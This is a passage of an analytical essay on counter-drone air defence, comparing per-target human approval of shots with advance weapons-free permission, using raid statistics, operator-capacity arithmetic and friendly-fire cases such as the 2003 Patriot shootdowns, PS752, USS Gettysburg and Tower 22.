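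Counting every weapon can also overestimate how many guns a base has, because several may have to fire at the same drone. For rifles and machine guns, the U.S. Army recommends volume fire, in which every soldier shoots at the same point ahead of the drone and lets it fly into the bullets, so a platoon with 30 rifles counts as one gun in the formula. Taran and colleagues describe a 23-millimetre anti-aircraft gun working apart from its unit as extremely ineffective, and want units to concentrate their fire. Three guns that must all fire at the same drone have the capacity of one, and a single operator can easily keep up with them.

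### How large the raids are

The Ukrainian Air Force counted a little over 800 drones in the largest Russian raid of 2025, on the night of 6 to 7 September. Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on 13 and 14 May 2026, in its largest raid up to mid-November 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). The attack killed 24 people in Kyiv.

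Monthly drone totals vary by source. *Россия пытается продавить Киев катализацией террора* (OBOZ.UA, 2026), an analysis by a Ukrainian news site and a group of military analysts, gives 8,150 drones for May 2026, the highest month on record, and 5,990 for November. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), from a blog that tallies both sides' raids, gives 6,421 for November, with 96 to 707 in each attack.

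Russia's defenders face even larger numbers, if their government's figures are right. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reported that the Russian Defence Ministry claimed 1,441 Ukrainian drones shot down on the night before 17 November 2026. The ministry had claimed 1,336 for the previous night. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 of that night's drones had headed for the Moscow region and that defenders had intercepted 191 on their approach to the city. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the Russian claims.

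These raids are spread over hours and over whole countries. UA.News' *Air Defense Forces Shot Down 161 Russian Drones Overnight* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Air Force counted 186 drones between 18:00 on 21 November and 08:00 the next morning, an average of one every four and a half minutes across all of Ukraine. The operator in the example can approve six a minute. If all 1,567 drones of the May raid had come within 12 hours, they would have arrived at about two a minute nationwide. Even if the 191 drones near Moscow had all come within one hour, they would have arrived at about three a minute.

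A single city sees far fewer drones on most days. Texty, a Ukrainian data journalism outlet, found that more than 630 drones reached the sky over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October 2026, or about eight a day (reported in Rannou, 2026, *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*). That was twice as many as in the same weeks of 2025.

Averages can mislead, because an attacker tries to make drones arrive together. Twenty drones in 80 seconds would overwhelm one operator even on a night when only 186 attacked the whole country. Taran and colleagues cite eyewitnesses who saw Shaheds strike mostly in pairs, a few seconds apart, but their paper dates from early in the drone campaign. Knowing whether operators are the bottleneck at a particular base requires the arrival times there, which armies rarely publish.

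If slow approval were the main limit on interception, defenders should stop the smallest share of drones in the busiest months. By OBOZ.UA's count, they stopped 94% in May 2026, the record month, 90% in July, the quietest month of the summer, and between 86% and 88% from August to November, when there were fewer drones than in May. This is weak evidence against the idea that volume overwhelms operators, because monthly totals don't show individual bad nights, Russia changed its drones during the year, and a government at war has reasons to overstate its successes.

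The change in drone types probably explains part of the fall. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces stopped 77% of 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds in the week of 22 to 28 November, but 91% of the slower drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. A faster drone leaves less time both to approve the shot and to take it, so it is unclear from these rates whether the time for approval or the time for shooting ran out first.

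Frontliner's *The fight against Shaheds* found that Ukrainian machine-gun crews in pickup trucks often face drones flying too high for their guns to reach. In those cases *K* is zero, and weapons-free status would not bring down any more drones.

### How Ukrainian crews get permission to fire

Ukraine has more experience of mass drone attacks than any other defender, and its written procedure in 2023 was closer to approving each target individually than to declaring a weapons-free zone. Taran and colleagues, officers writing for the General Staff and a military training centre, describe the defence of a military site with a no-fly zone above it. Anyone who sees or hears a drone reports it to the commander immediately. The commander of the anti-aircraft platoon, apparently with permission from the head of the site, orders fire on the drone in the zone. The crew takes its places and fires when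 the drone comes within reach. Soldiers with rifles also wait for an order from their immediate commander.

The no-fly zone helps crews identify targets, since nothing friendly should be there, but it does not give them permission to fire. Commanders assign targets in short radio messages that name a gun and a direction, or a building the drone is flying over. Before any attack, they also mark no-fire sectors, and crews can fit stops that keep a gun from swinging or tilting into them. Taran and colleagues, however, list independent fire by an anti-aircraft unit as an available method, which would give the unit more freedom.

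This arrangement puts the person who gives permission close to the weapon. In November 2022 three Ukrainian national guardsmen with a twin machine gun spotted a Shahed through a thermal imager with a range of up to 1,500 metres. At 140 kilometres an hour the drone would cover that distance in 39 seconds, and it would cross the 600-metre range of their searchlight in about 15. They fired 120 rounds at a range of 300 metres and brought it down. A commander on the same truck could have approved the shot after the crew saw the drone, but a headquarters in another town could hardly have done so in time.

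In 2026 crews still worked within limits set by higher command. *“Небо” проти “Шахедів”* (2026), an interview by the Ukrainian television news service TSN with the commander of a special operations fire group, describes a team of five with three machine guns. The commander takes orders from a duty officer and covers an assigned sector with up to five approved firing points, from which the team may move three to five kilometres. After hours of waiting, the team has seconds to shoot. Headquarters has already decided where the team works, and it can tell the group about a drone minutes before anyone on the truck sees it.

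Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, seemed to go further in 2026 when he asked air defenders "not to wait for commands from the command", according to Euromaidan Press' *Flash warns air defense crews not to wait for orders*. He mainly wanted to keep crews alive. Russian operators now steer some Shaheds in real time and use one drone to draw a crew's fire while a second attacks the crew. Beskrestnov told crews to camouflage themselves, change positions, keep someone watching for the second drone and avoid shooting carelessly, because firing reveals where they are. A crew therefore has a reason to let some drones pass, but an automatic gun would not take this into account unless someone had written it into the settings.

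The Ukrainian system handles mass attacks largely by adding teams. Each new truck brings its own commander and guns, so the system can approve more shots as it gains firepower. Interceptor drones can work the same way if a pilot steers each one to its target. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that interceptor drones had destroyed more than 33,000 enemy drones in March 2026, according to 24 Kanal's *Російські "Шахеди" полюють на мобільні вогневі групи*. That is several times the number Russia sends on long-range raids in a month, so most must have been smaller types near the front.

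### What officials and experiments add

In February 2021, before the large raids on Ukraine began, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". He expected swarms of hundreds or even thousands of drones, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. Against those, he wanted systems either to give operators firing solutions as fast as possible or to "operate within a set of parameters". The second option is advance permission, and "at some point" could include an officer setting the parameters the day before.

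Under the Pentagon task force's 2026 handbook, a person still decides whether to fire, at least outside heavy combat. A human operator also makes that decision in U.S. Africa Command's CURTAIN CALL project, which launches a swarm of drones against incoming ones. The project's test at Livermore included both a single drone and a coordinated attack by several, DroneXL (2026) reported. The command said the system tracked the threats and reacted faster than in its first demonstration there. That suggests the machine's part of the sequence is getting shorter, so the operator's part will take up a larger share of the time.

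Few published experiments separate the time people take to decide from the time weapons take to fire. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) comes close, although it simulated a team of flying and ground robots rather than an air defence. The software released a mission only when it had both a threat confirmation and a supervisor's authorisation, each of which expired after a set time. The experimenters delayed the supervisor's decision by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after the first confirmation and ran each case 20 times. With delays of up to 10 seconds, the software released the mission in every run as soon as the authorisation arrived. With a 20-second delay, it never released the mission, because the confirmation had expired before the authorisation arrived and no new one came while the authorisation was valid.

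The result follows partly from the design, since the designers chose the expiry time and intended late authorisations to fail. It is still useful for air defence because it shows how a small increase in delay can take a system from complete success to complete failure. A longer expiry time would give the supervisor more time to think but would also let the robots act on older information. The experimenters therefore advise basing it on both the expected human response time and how often the sensors send data.

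Trials with real weapons are harder to interpret. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* describes a Pentagon demonstration in which eight counter-drone systems faced up to 50 drones of different types, attacking simultaneously from different directions. A count of the drones that got through would not show whether an operator or a gun had been too slow. To find out, the organisers would have to run the same raid twice, once with per-target approval and once under weapons free, and record the delay before a decision on each drone and the further delay before a weapon was available.

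Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has proposed giving people at least five seconds to review lethal decisions that are not urgent. The proposal exempts defence against incoming fire, where physics limits the time available. In the example above, though, a five-second approval for each target would not slow the defence much. One operator could approve 16 targets in 80 seconds, one more than three guns can destroy. Five seconds may be too short to judge an unfamiliar track soundly, but a person would have time to approve each target.

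### Adding operators

The number of operators a base needs is roughly the number of guns multiplied by the approval time and divided by the time per kill. With three guns, 10 seconds per approval and 16 seconds per kill, the result is 1.9, so two operators are enough. With 12 such guns it is 7.5, so the base needs eight.

Operators also have to avoid approving the same drone twice while another goes unnoticed. Giving each one half of the sky would prevent this, but it works poorly when the attack is uneven. If 16 of the 20 drones come from the north, the northern operator can approve only eight, the southern operator approves the four from the south and then has nothing to do, and the base stops 12 drones instead of 15. A shared screen on which each operator claims a track would avoid this but require some coordination. Each post also needs at least three people a day in eight-hour shifts,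 and most of them will see no drones on most nights, which makes it harder to stay attentive.

A large base with a few guns can still fairly easily spare enough operators for a person to judge every shot. A platoon in a trench cannot, and neither can a base whose weapons fire so quickly that it would need dozens of operators.

### One approval for a group of tracks

An operator can also approve several drones at once. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to check a group of five tracks. One operator could then approve all 20 drones in 80 seconds, and the three guns would again be the limit, at 15 drones.

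Approving tracks together saves time on the facts they share. The operator checks once whether friendly drones are due, whether a helicopter is in the area and whether the road under the line of fire is empty. Anything specific to one track, such as a weak friend-or-foe reply or an odd speed, still needs its own check. If the five drones are flying side by side on the same course, the shared facts cover most of what matters. If they are coming from five directions, the operator has to check five pieces of ground and saves very little time.

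The scope of the operator's approval also matters. If the operator approves five specific tracks, a sixth that joins them later isn't covered, so a stray scout drone that enters the raid can't be shot at until someone has checked it. This is close to the "specific target group" in the Pentagon's directive, which the operator must select. An approval for everything coming from the north covers the sixth drone too, and amounts to a small, temporary weapons-free zone.

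CURTAIN CALL seems closer to a weapons-free zone. Once the operator approves, the defensive swarm launches and forms a barrier in front of whatever is approaching. The operator approves after seeing a threat, and so is judging an actual attack. But a drone that arrives behind the first group would meet the same barrier without anyone having considered that drone, unless the operator can call the swarm back in time.

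When an operator approves a list of tracks, the approval can move from an enemy drone to a friendly one, because a radar may merge two drones that fly close together into one track or swap their labels. A group approval should therefore expire after a short time, or as soon as the radar loses one of the tracks.

### Permission that starts above a set number of tracks

A commander could require approval for each target on ordinary nights and let the guns fire automatically only when too many drones appear at once. The formula gives a starting point for setting that threshold. In the example, one operator can handle eight drones in 80 seconds, so automatic fire would begin at the ninth. Reaching that number of tracks would then be one more event that changes the weapons control status.

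The number of tracks is not enough to decide when to switch to automatic fire. With a single gun, the base stops five drones under either form of permission, so switching at nine tracks would add the risks of automatic fire without stopping any more drones. The commander has to make the switch depend on whether guns are idle because nobody has approved a target for them.

An attacker can also reach the threshold on purpose. Russia already mixes cheap decoys into its raids, and a dozen of them might be enough to put a base's guns into automatic mode when the attacker chooses, perhaps as the base's own drones are returning. Flocks of birds or radar errors could also trigger automatic mode by accident. A higher threshold makes this less likely, but leaves a wider range of raids in which the single operator falls behind.

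Ending automatic fire raises a similar problem. If the guns return to manual as soon as the number of drones drops to eight, they may switch back and forth several times in one raid, and the operator may not know who is responsible for the next shot. A fixed period is easier to follow, such as two minutes of automatic fire followed by a return to manual unless someone renews it.

The commander could also have the count sound an alarm and let the duty officer release the guns. If the officer takes 10 seconds and the drones are already in range, each gun has 70 seconds left, enough for four kills, and the base stops 12 drones. That is three fewer than under weapons free, but six more than one operator can stop by approving each target when there is no warning. If the radar gives 10 seconds of warning, the officer can decide before the drones come into range, and the base stops all 15 that its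 guns can reach.

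## Whether a zone can separate hostile drones from aircraft, friendly drones and people below

The saturation calculations included only enemy drones. In practice, defenders usually have their own drones in the air, and a helicopter or an airliner may be passing nearby. Weapons-free status is safe only if almost everything unidentified inside the zone is hostile.

### Forty hostile drones and five friendly ones

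Suppose that 40 hostile drones and five friendly ones are inside a weapons-free zone during a raid, and that the guns have time to fire at all of them and never miss. The crew fails to recognise one of the five friendly drones, perhaps because it has no transponder and has strayed from its route. The crew can positively identify 70% of the hostile drones.

Under weapons free, the guns destroy all 40 hostile drones and one of the five friendly drones. Under weapons tight, they destroy only the 28 hostile drones that the crew has identified, so all five friendly drones survive but 12 hostile drones get through.

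The choice of status therefore matters only for the 13 drones that nobody can identify, 12 of them hostile and one friendly. About 92% are hostile, so a commander who would rather lose a scout drone than a fuel depot will choose weapons free.

The balance between extra hostile drones stopped and friendly drones destroyed depends on the size of the raid and how well the crew identifies drones. If there are *H* hostile and *F* friendly drones, and the crew identifies a share *h* of the hostile ones and fails to recognize a share *m* of the friendly ones, weapons free stops *H*(1 − *h*) more hostile drones than weapons tight and destroys *Fm* friendly ones. The fractions in the table are averages over many nights.

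| Drones in the zone | Extra hostile drones stopped under weapons free | Friendly drones destroyed | Hostile share of the doubtful drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large raid: 40 hostile, 5 friendly | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| Small raid: 10 hostile, 5 friendly | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Quiet night: 1 hostile, 5 friendly | 0.3 | 1 | 23% |
| Large raid, with 95% of hostile drones identified | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Large raid, with no friendly drones recognised | 12 | 5 | 71% |

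On a quiet night, defenders under weapons free lose about three friendly drones for each extra hostile drone they stop. A permission that runs from 22:00 to 04:00 can therefore be justified during the raid but not for the rest of the night. Better sensors also weaken the case for weapons free, because they leave fewer hostile drones unidentified.

The last row matters because identification failures tend to happen together. If the base's own equipment breaks down, the crew can't identify any of the five friendly drones.

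This example makes weapons tight look slightly better than it is, because nobody in it mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one. If the crew wrongly labelled one friendly drone in ten as hostile, they would also destroy an average of half a friendly drone per raid under weapons tight.

### One crewed aircraft in the zone

Suppose a medical helicopter with four people aboard is also present. The simplest way to compare the risk to it with the risk from the drones is to count expected deaths. If one person dies for every ten drones that get through, weapons tight, which lets in 12, leads to 1.2 deaths on average. If the defending crew fails to recognise the helicopter as often as it fails to recognise a friendly drone, one time in five, weapons free leads to 0.8 deaths on average, which is still slightly better.

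With an airliner carrying 150 people, the same error rate leads to 30 deaths on average. Weapons free saves lives overall only if the crew fails to recognise the airliner less than about one time in 125. On the quiet night, when weapons tight lets in only 0.3 drones on average, even with the helicopter, weapons free saves lives overall only if the crew fails to recognise it less than about one time in 130.

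These results depend on how deadly the drones are. One drone killed three people at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, in 2024. If each of the 12 drones killed as many, the total would be 36, more than the 30 expected deaths on the airliner. But a commander would need good evidence to assume that every drone will hit a building full of sleeping people. The passengers also have no part in the fighting.

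Putting helicopters and aeroplanes under weapons hold would avoid this trade-off only if defenders could tell that an aircraft was crewed. In several of the worst recorded errors, air defenders mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile.

### Two friendly jets and 41,000 flights

American and allied Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would report about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Patriot did better than that. It destroyed two friendly aircraft, and it definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably stopped the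 ninth.

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query, received no friendly reply and launched a missile, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

The battery had much narrower permission to fire than weapons free. It was there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air defence role, but its rules of engagement let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The crew followed those rules, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry.

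The narrow permission failed because the computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. A commander who writes "small radar echo, 15 to 130 miles an hour" into an order for automatic guns takes the same kind of risk.

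Several other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have shown it. If so, the crew would not have known to use the procedures for returning with a dead transponder. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider air picture. The return route's planners had not allowed for the area the Patriot missiles could reach.

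Per-target approval did not save the Tornado, because the crew itself had about a minute to decide on this track and chose to fire. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, since the jet's flight path was changing. Approval from someone with the full air picture would have been a better check, but this battery had a poor connection to anyone with that picture. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited.

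On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, the type of target the batteries were there to destroy. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its findings, which omits who approved the launch, so it is hard to judge whether per-target approval would have helped. An operator who knew that strike aircraft were returning might have questioned the classification. But according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and their awareness of aircraft had declined.

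The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control. It also wanted safe return corridors and repairs to the main friend-or-foe system, which had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. More operator control would help little if the transponders still failed.

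### Airliners near an alerted air defence

Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. According to the final accident report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the operator of the Tor-M1 missile launcher needed an order from a coordination centre before firing, and was not allowed to fire if he could not reach it. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees and an airliner climbing away from Tehran seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator's message to the centre did not get through, and he fired without an answer.

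Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens on the flight, dismissed the report as incomplete. If the report is right about the rule, the operator already needed approval for each target, and obeying that rule would have saved the airliner. A launcher that could not fire without a code from the coordination centre would have enforced the rule, but it also could not have fired at a real cruise missile while the link was down.

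Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whatever the operator believed. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it let civilian flights continue.

A drone raid can put airliners in the same position. On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Russian air defence missiles exploded near it, and the damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea before crashing in Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people aboard died. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged Russia's part. The Russian crew's rules for firing are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they amounted to weapons free.

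### Friendly jets during drone and missile attacks

The U.S. Navy cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s early on 22 December 2024. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

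Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, earlier than the Americans expected. The jets were approaching the carrier to land, but the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that operators had tagged the two jets "unknown", and the ship later identified the first one as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

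The identification failures happened at the same time, as in the last row of the table. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had broken down several times in the preceding days and hours. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had taken over in the cruiser's command centre as the jets were returning.

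The public accounts of the investigation, which the Navy released with heavy redactions, do not give the weapons control status, but they show that the captain personally decided to engage. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" because the full range of information available to the crew weighed against engaging, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Per-target approval was therefore in place and failed. The captain relied on a team that could not give him an accurate picture, and other sailors did not challenge him forcefully enough.

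Approval from someone else might have worked better, such as from the carrier, which was bringing the jets in and had its own reasons to know where they were. But the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training and cohesion among the causes.

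A limit written in advance might also have protected the jets. For example, a rule could have barred firing missiles at anything on the carrier's landing approach without the carrier's consent. The drawback is that an enemy missile could come in along the same path.

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed the mistake and said all six crew members had ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data still listed the jets as friendly-fire losses in September.

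It is less certain who fired. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, was responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were reportedly entering the country. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), which also drew on the Journal, reports that an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port and that the Kuwaitis were on edge. Central Command has not confirmed that a fighter was responsible, and the permission to fire in force at the time is not public.

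If the press accounts are right, a pilot chose to fire, so requiring a human decision on each target would not have been enough here either. Requiring pilots to see a target before firing might have helped. An F-15 normally flies several times faster than a propeller drone, which should have been a warning if the pilot was looking for drones.

These cases are weak evidence against weapons free in particular. In the Tornado, Tehran and Gettysburg cases, people fired because they believed they had identified an attacker, not because the order allowed them to fire at something unknown. Weapons tight would have permitted the same shots once somebody with the authority had declared the track hostile. The cases are stronger evidence against any arrangement, including per-target approval, in which everyone depends on the same faulty information.

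### Tower 22

A drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 at Tower 22 on 28 January 2024, after the outpost's defenders failed to act. The outpost had asked for a system that could shoot drones down, but U.S. Army Central refused because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. This left the outpost with only electronic defences and no suitable weapon to fire, so a weapons-free order would have made no difference.

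Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the Army's investigation. About 90 minutes before the strike, the outpost received a warning that militias were discussing an attack. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone return. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone and left the main camera on it. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or told people to take cover. About four minutes later it hit the living quarters.

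Initially, The Intercept (2024) reported that a preliminary inquiry had concluded that the defenders never detected the drone, while FLYING reported that they might have confused it with the returning American one. The later investigation focused on the crew. Soldiers recalled seeing two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter, and they could not tell from the radars whether an object was a drone.

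Automatic guns under weapons free would probably have fired at the attacking drone, because it was unidentified and heading for the base. But a friendly drone was landing at the time, so the crew would have needed to exclude its landing path or switch the guns off for a few minutes. Investigators thought the militants might have timed the attack to coincide with the landing, in which case it would have come during those minutes.

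A person could also have approved a shot in time, since four minutes is eight times as long as the supply base has against an attack drone at the edge of its zone. The crew needed a rule requiring somebody to classify every unknown track, and someone with clear authority to act on the result. An enlisted soldier was running the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", investigators found. Advance permission would have settled who could act, but it would not have ensured that anyone looked at the screen.

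### Friendly drones over the front line

The Tower 22 crew had to keep track of one friendly drone, but a platoon on the Ukrainian front may have dozens overhead, many of them the same Chinese-made quadcopters that the enemy flies. Ukrainian drone pilots have complained to reporters that friendly troops jam or shoot at drones they do not recognise.

Reliable counts of drones brought down by their own side are hard to find, because a pilot who loses the video signal often cannot tell whether the cause was a bullet, a jammer or a flat battery. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to all causes. If friendly troops caused one in 20 of those losses, they would have been destroying about 500 of their own drones a month, but that share is a guess.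 Jamming probably causes more of these friendly losses than gunfire, because a jammer can disrupt every drone on the same frequencies at once.

The formula shows why a front-line trench is a poor place for weapons free. Suppose ten hostile and ten friendly quadcopters pass over in an hour, and soldiers can recognise only two in ten of either kind. Under weapons free, they would destroy eight friendly drones to stop eight more hostile ones. The platoon might still accept this if the hostile drones carried explosives and the friendly ones only cameras, but a neighbouring unit that owned the friendly drones would probably object.

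An interceptor drone with a camera gives its pilot another look at the target just before impact. This helps distinguish friendly drones from hostile ones if they differ in shape or carry visible markings, but it helps less at night or if the enemy copies the markings. Drone pilots can also radio the trenches before each flight, which is cheaper but depends on working radios and on soldiers remembering the message.

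### People below

A gun can hurt people on the ground even when every target has been correctly identified. In October 1989, during a U.S. Navy exercise, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso shot down a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. The drone was no longer a threat, but another ship, USS Iwo Jima, had come into the line of fire. Rounds struck its bridge, killing an officer and wounding a sailor.

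A heavy machine-gun bullet can travel more than six kilometres, so the area it could hit around the supply base is about 14 times as large as the base's one-mile circle.

By a rough calculation, the bullets fired to shoot down a raid of 200 drones would hit an average of 0.06 people in countryside and three in a city. This assumes that each drone takes 120 rounds, as the Ukrainian guardsmen's Shahed did, and that the 24,000 rounds fall evenly over a circle with a radius of six kilometres. It also assumes that a person presents a target of half a square metre, that 5% of people are outdoors, and that the countryside has 100 people per square kilometre and the city 5,000.

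If all 200 drones got through and one person died for every ten drones, 20 people would die, so on these invented figures firing over the city could still save lives. But bullets come down in strips along the lines of fire, so a road under the guns' main direction would be hit by far more of them than most of the city. Bullets fired at low drones are also more dangerous than those fired nearly straight up, because they keep more of their speed.

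Better ammunition reduces the danger to people below. The land-based Phalanx fires shells that explode in the air if they miss, so that fragments fall instead of whole shells. Missiles usually have a similar mechanism, but it can fail. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish prosecutors concluded in 2023 that it was a Ukrainian air defence missile. The village was far outside any area that the missile's crew was defending.

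Figures for harm from falling debris are less reliable. Ukrainian and Russian officials often blame debris for damage and casualties after a raid. This is sometimes true, but it is also less embarrassing for them than admitting that a drone reached its target.

Defenders can reduce the danger from both bullets and wreckage by destroying drones further out, over empty land. The U.S. Army recommends placing weapons for early engagement partly for this reason and partly because it lowers the risk to friendly forces. The Army also notes that weapons moved forward in one direction no longer cover every direction equally. If the supply base moved its guns into the empty hills to the north, fewer bullets and less wreckage would fall on the village to the south, but a drone from the south would meet a weaker defence.

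## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong engagement in time

Guns that destroy drones further out must also fire sooner, which leaves a supervisor less time to stop them if the target is wrong. Several arguments for advance permission depend on the supervisor being able to do so. The Pentagon's exemption for automatic base defence applies only if a person can stop the guns, and Docherty accepts Iron Dome and Phalanx partly because a person can override them.

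### What a veto takes

To veto a shot that the system would otherwise take, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong with a track, work out what it is, decide to stop the engagement and get the command to the weapon. With a gun, all of this must happen before it fires, because nobody can recall bullets. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and might be able to abort an interceptor drone that still has a radio link, so in those cases the deadline is impact.

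Suppose a neighbouring unit's fixed-wing drone, whose transponder has failed, strays into the supply base's zone at 115 miles an hour. The display marks it as a target at the edge of the zone, a mile out, and the guns open fire at half a mile. The drone covers the half mile between those points in about 16 seconds. The supervisor takes four seconds to notice the track, six to compare it with the list of friendly flights and two to decide, and the command takes two more to reach the guns. These invented times add up to 14 seconds, so the supervisor saves the drone with about two seconds to spare.

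| Situation | Time until the guns fire | Time the veto takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone, supervisor free | 16 seconds | 14 seconds | Saved, with 2 seconds to spare |
| The same drone, but the supervisor spends the first 10 seconds on another track | 16 seconds | 24 seconds | 8 seconds too late |
| Friendly quadcopter at 30 miles an hour, supervisor free | 60 seconds | 14 seconds | Saved, with 46 seconds to spare |
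| Fixed-wing drone that appears over a hill half a mile away | 6 seconds | 14 seconds | 8 seconds too late |

The six-second figure in the last row is the reaction time that Bode and Watts found for several short-range systems. An interceptor drone would give the supervisor slightly more time. If it launched after six seconds and flew at 150 miles an hour, it would hit the target about four seconds later, so the veto would still come four seconds too late.

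The quadcopter is the most encouraging case for defenders of advance permission, because many friendly drones are just as slow. But during a raid, the guns are most likely to be in automatic mode and the supervisor is most likely to be looking at something else.

Experiments tend to make the supervisor's job easier than this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people with no drone expertise watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. A sound alerted them to a critical situation, and the video stopped ten seconds later. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options, so they had up to 17 seconds in total after an alarm they were expecting. The supervisor at the supply base may have no alarm and may have waited weeks for anything to happen.

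### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

The best evidence about real supervisors comes from the Patriot missile system. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work on air defence. He studied Patriot while the Army was developing it, and led its efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the system shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Those efforts began after Major General Michael Vane asked in an email how to make operators vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

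According to Hawley, watching a system that is usually right is hard mental work that people cannot keep up for long. Automation leaves operators with less to do but more indicators to watch. When something abnormal happens, they are slower to notice it and take longer to get back into control. In the timeline, this would lengthen the four seconds of noticing and the six of understanding, and a better stop button cannot shorten either.

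Hawley and Bode and Watts all describe crews who trusted the system too much. Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army proud of Patriot's automatic mode. A long run of successes encourages operators to skip checks they would otherwise make. Hawley warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior warrant officer on the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

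Hawley argues that automation does not reduce the need for skilled operators, because a supervisor has to know how the software reaches its decisions to recognise when it has gone wrong. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its labels. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened during tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

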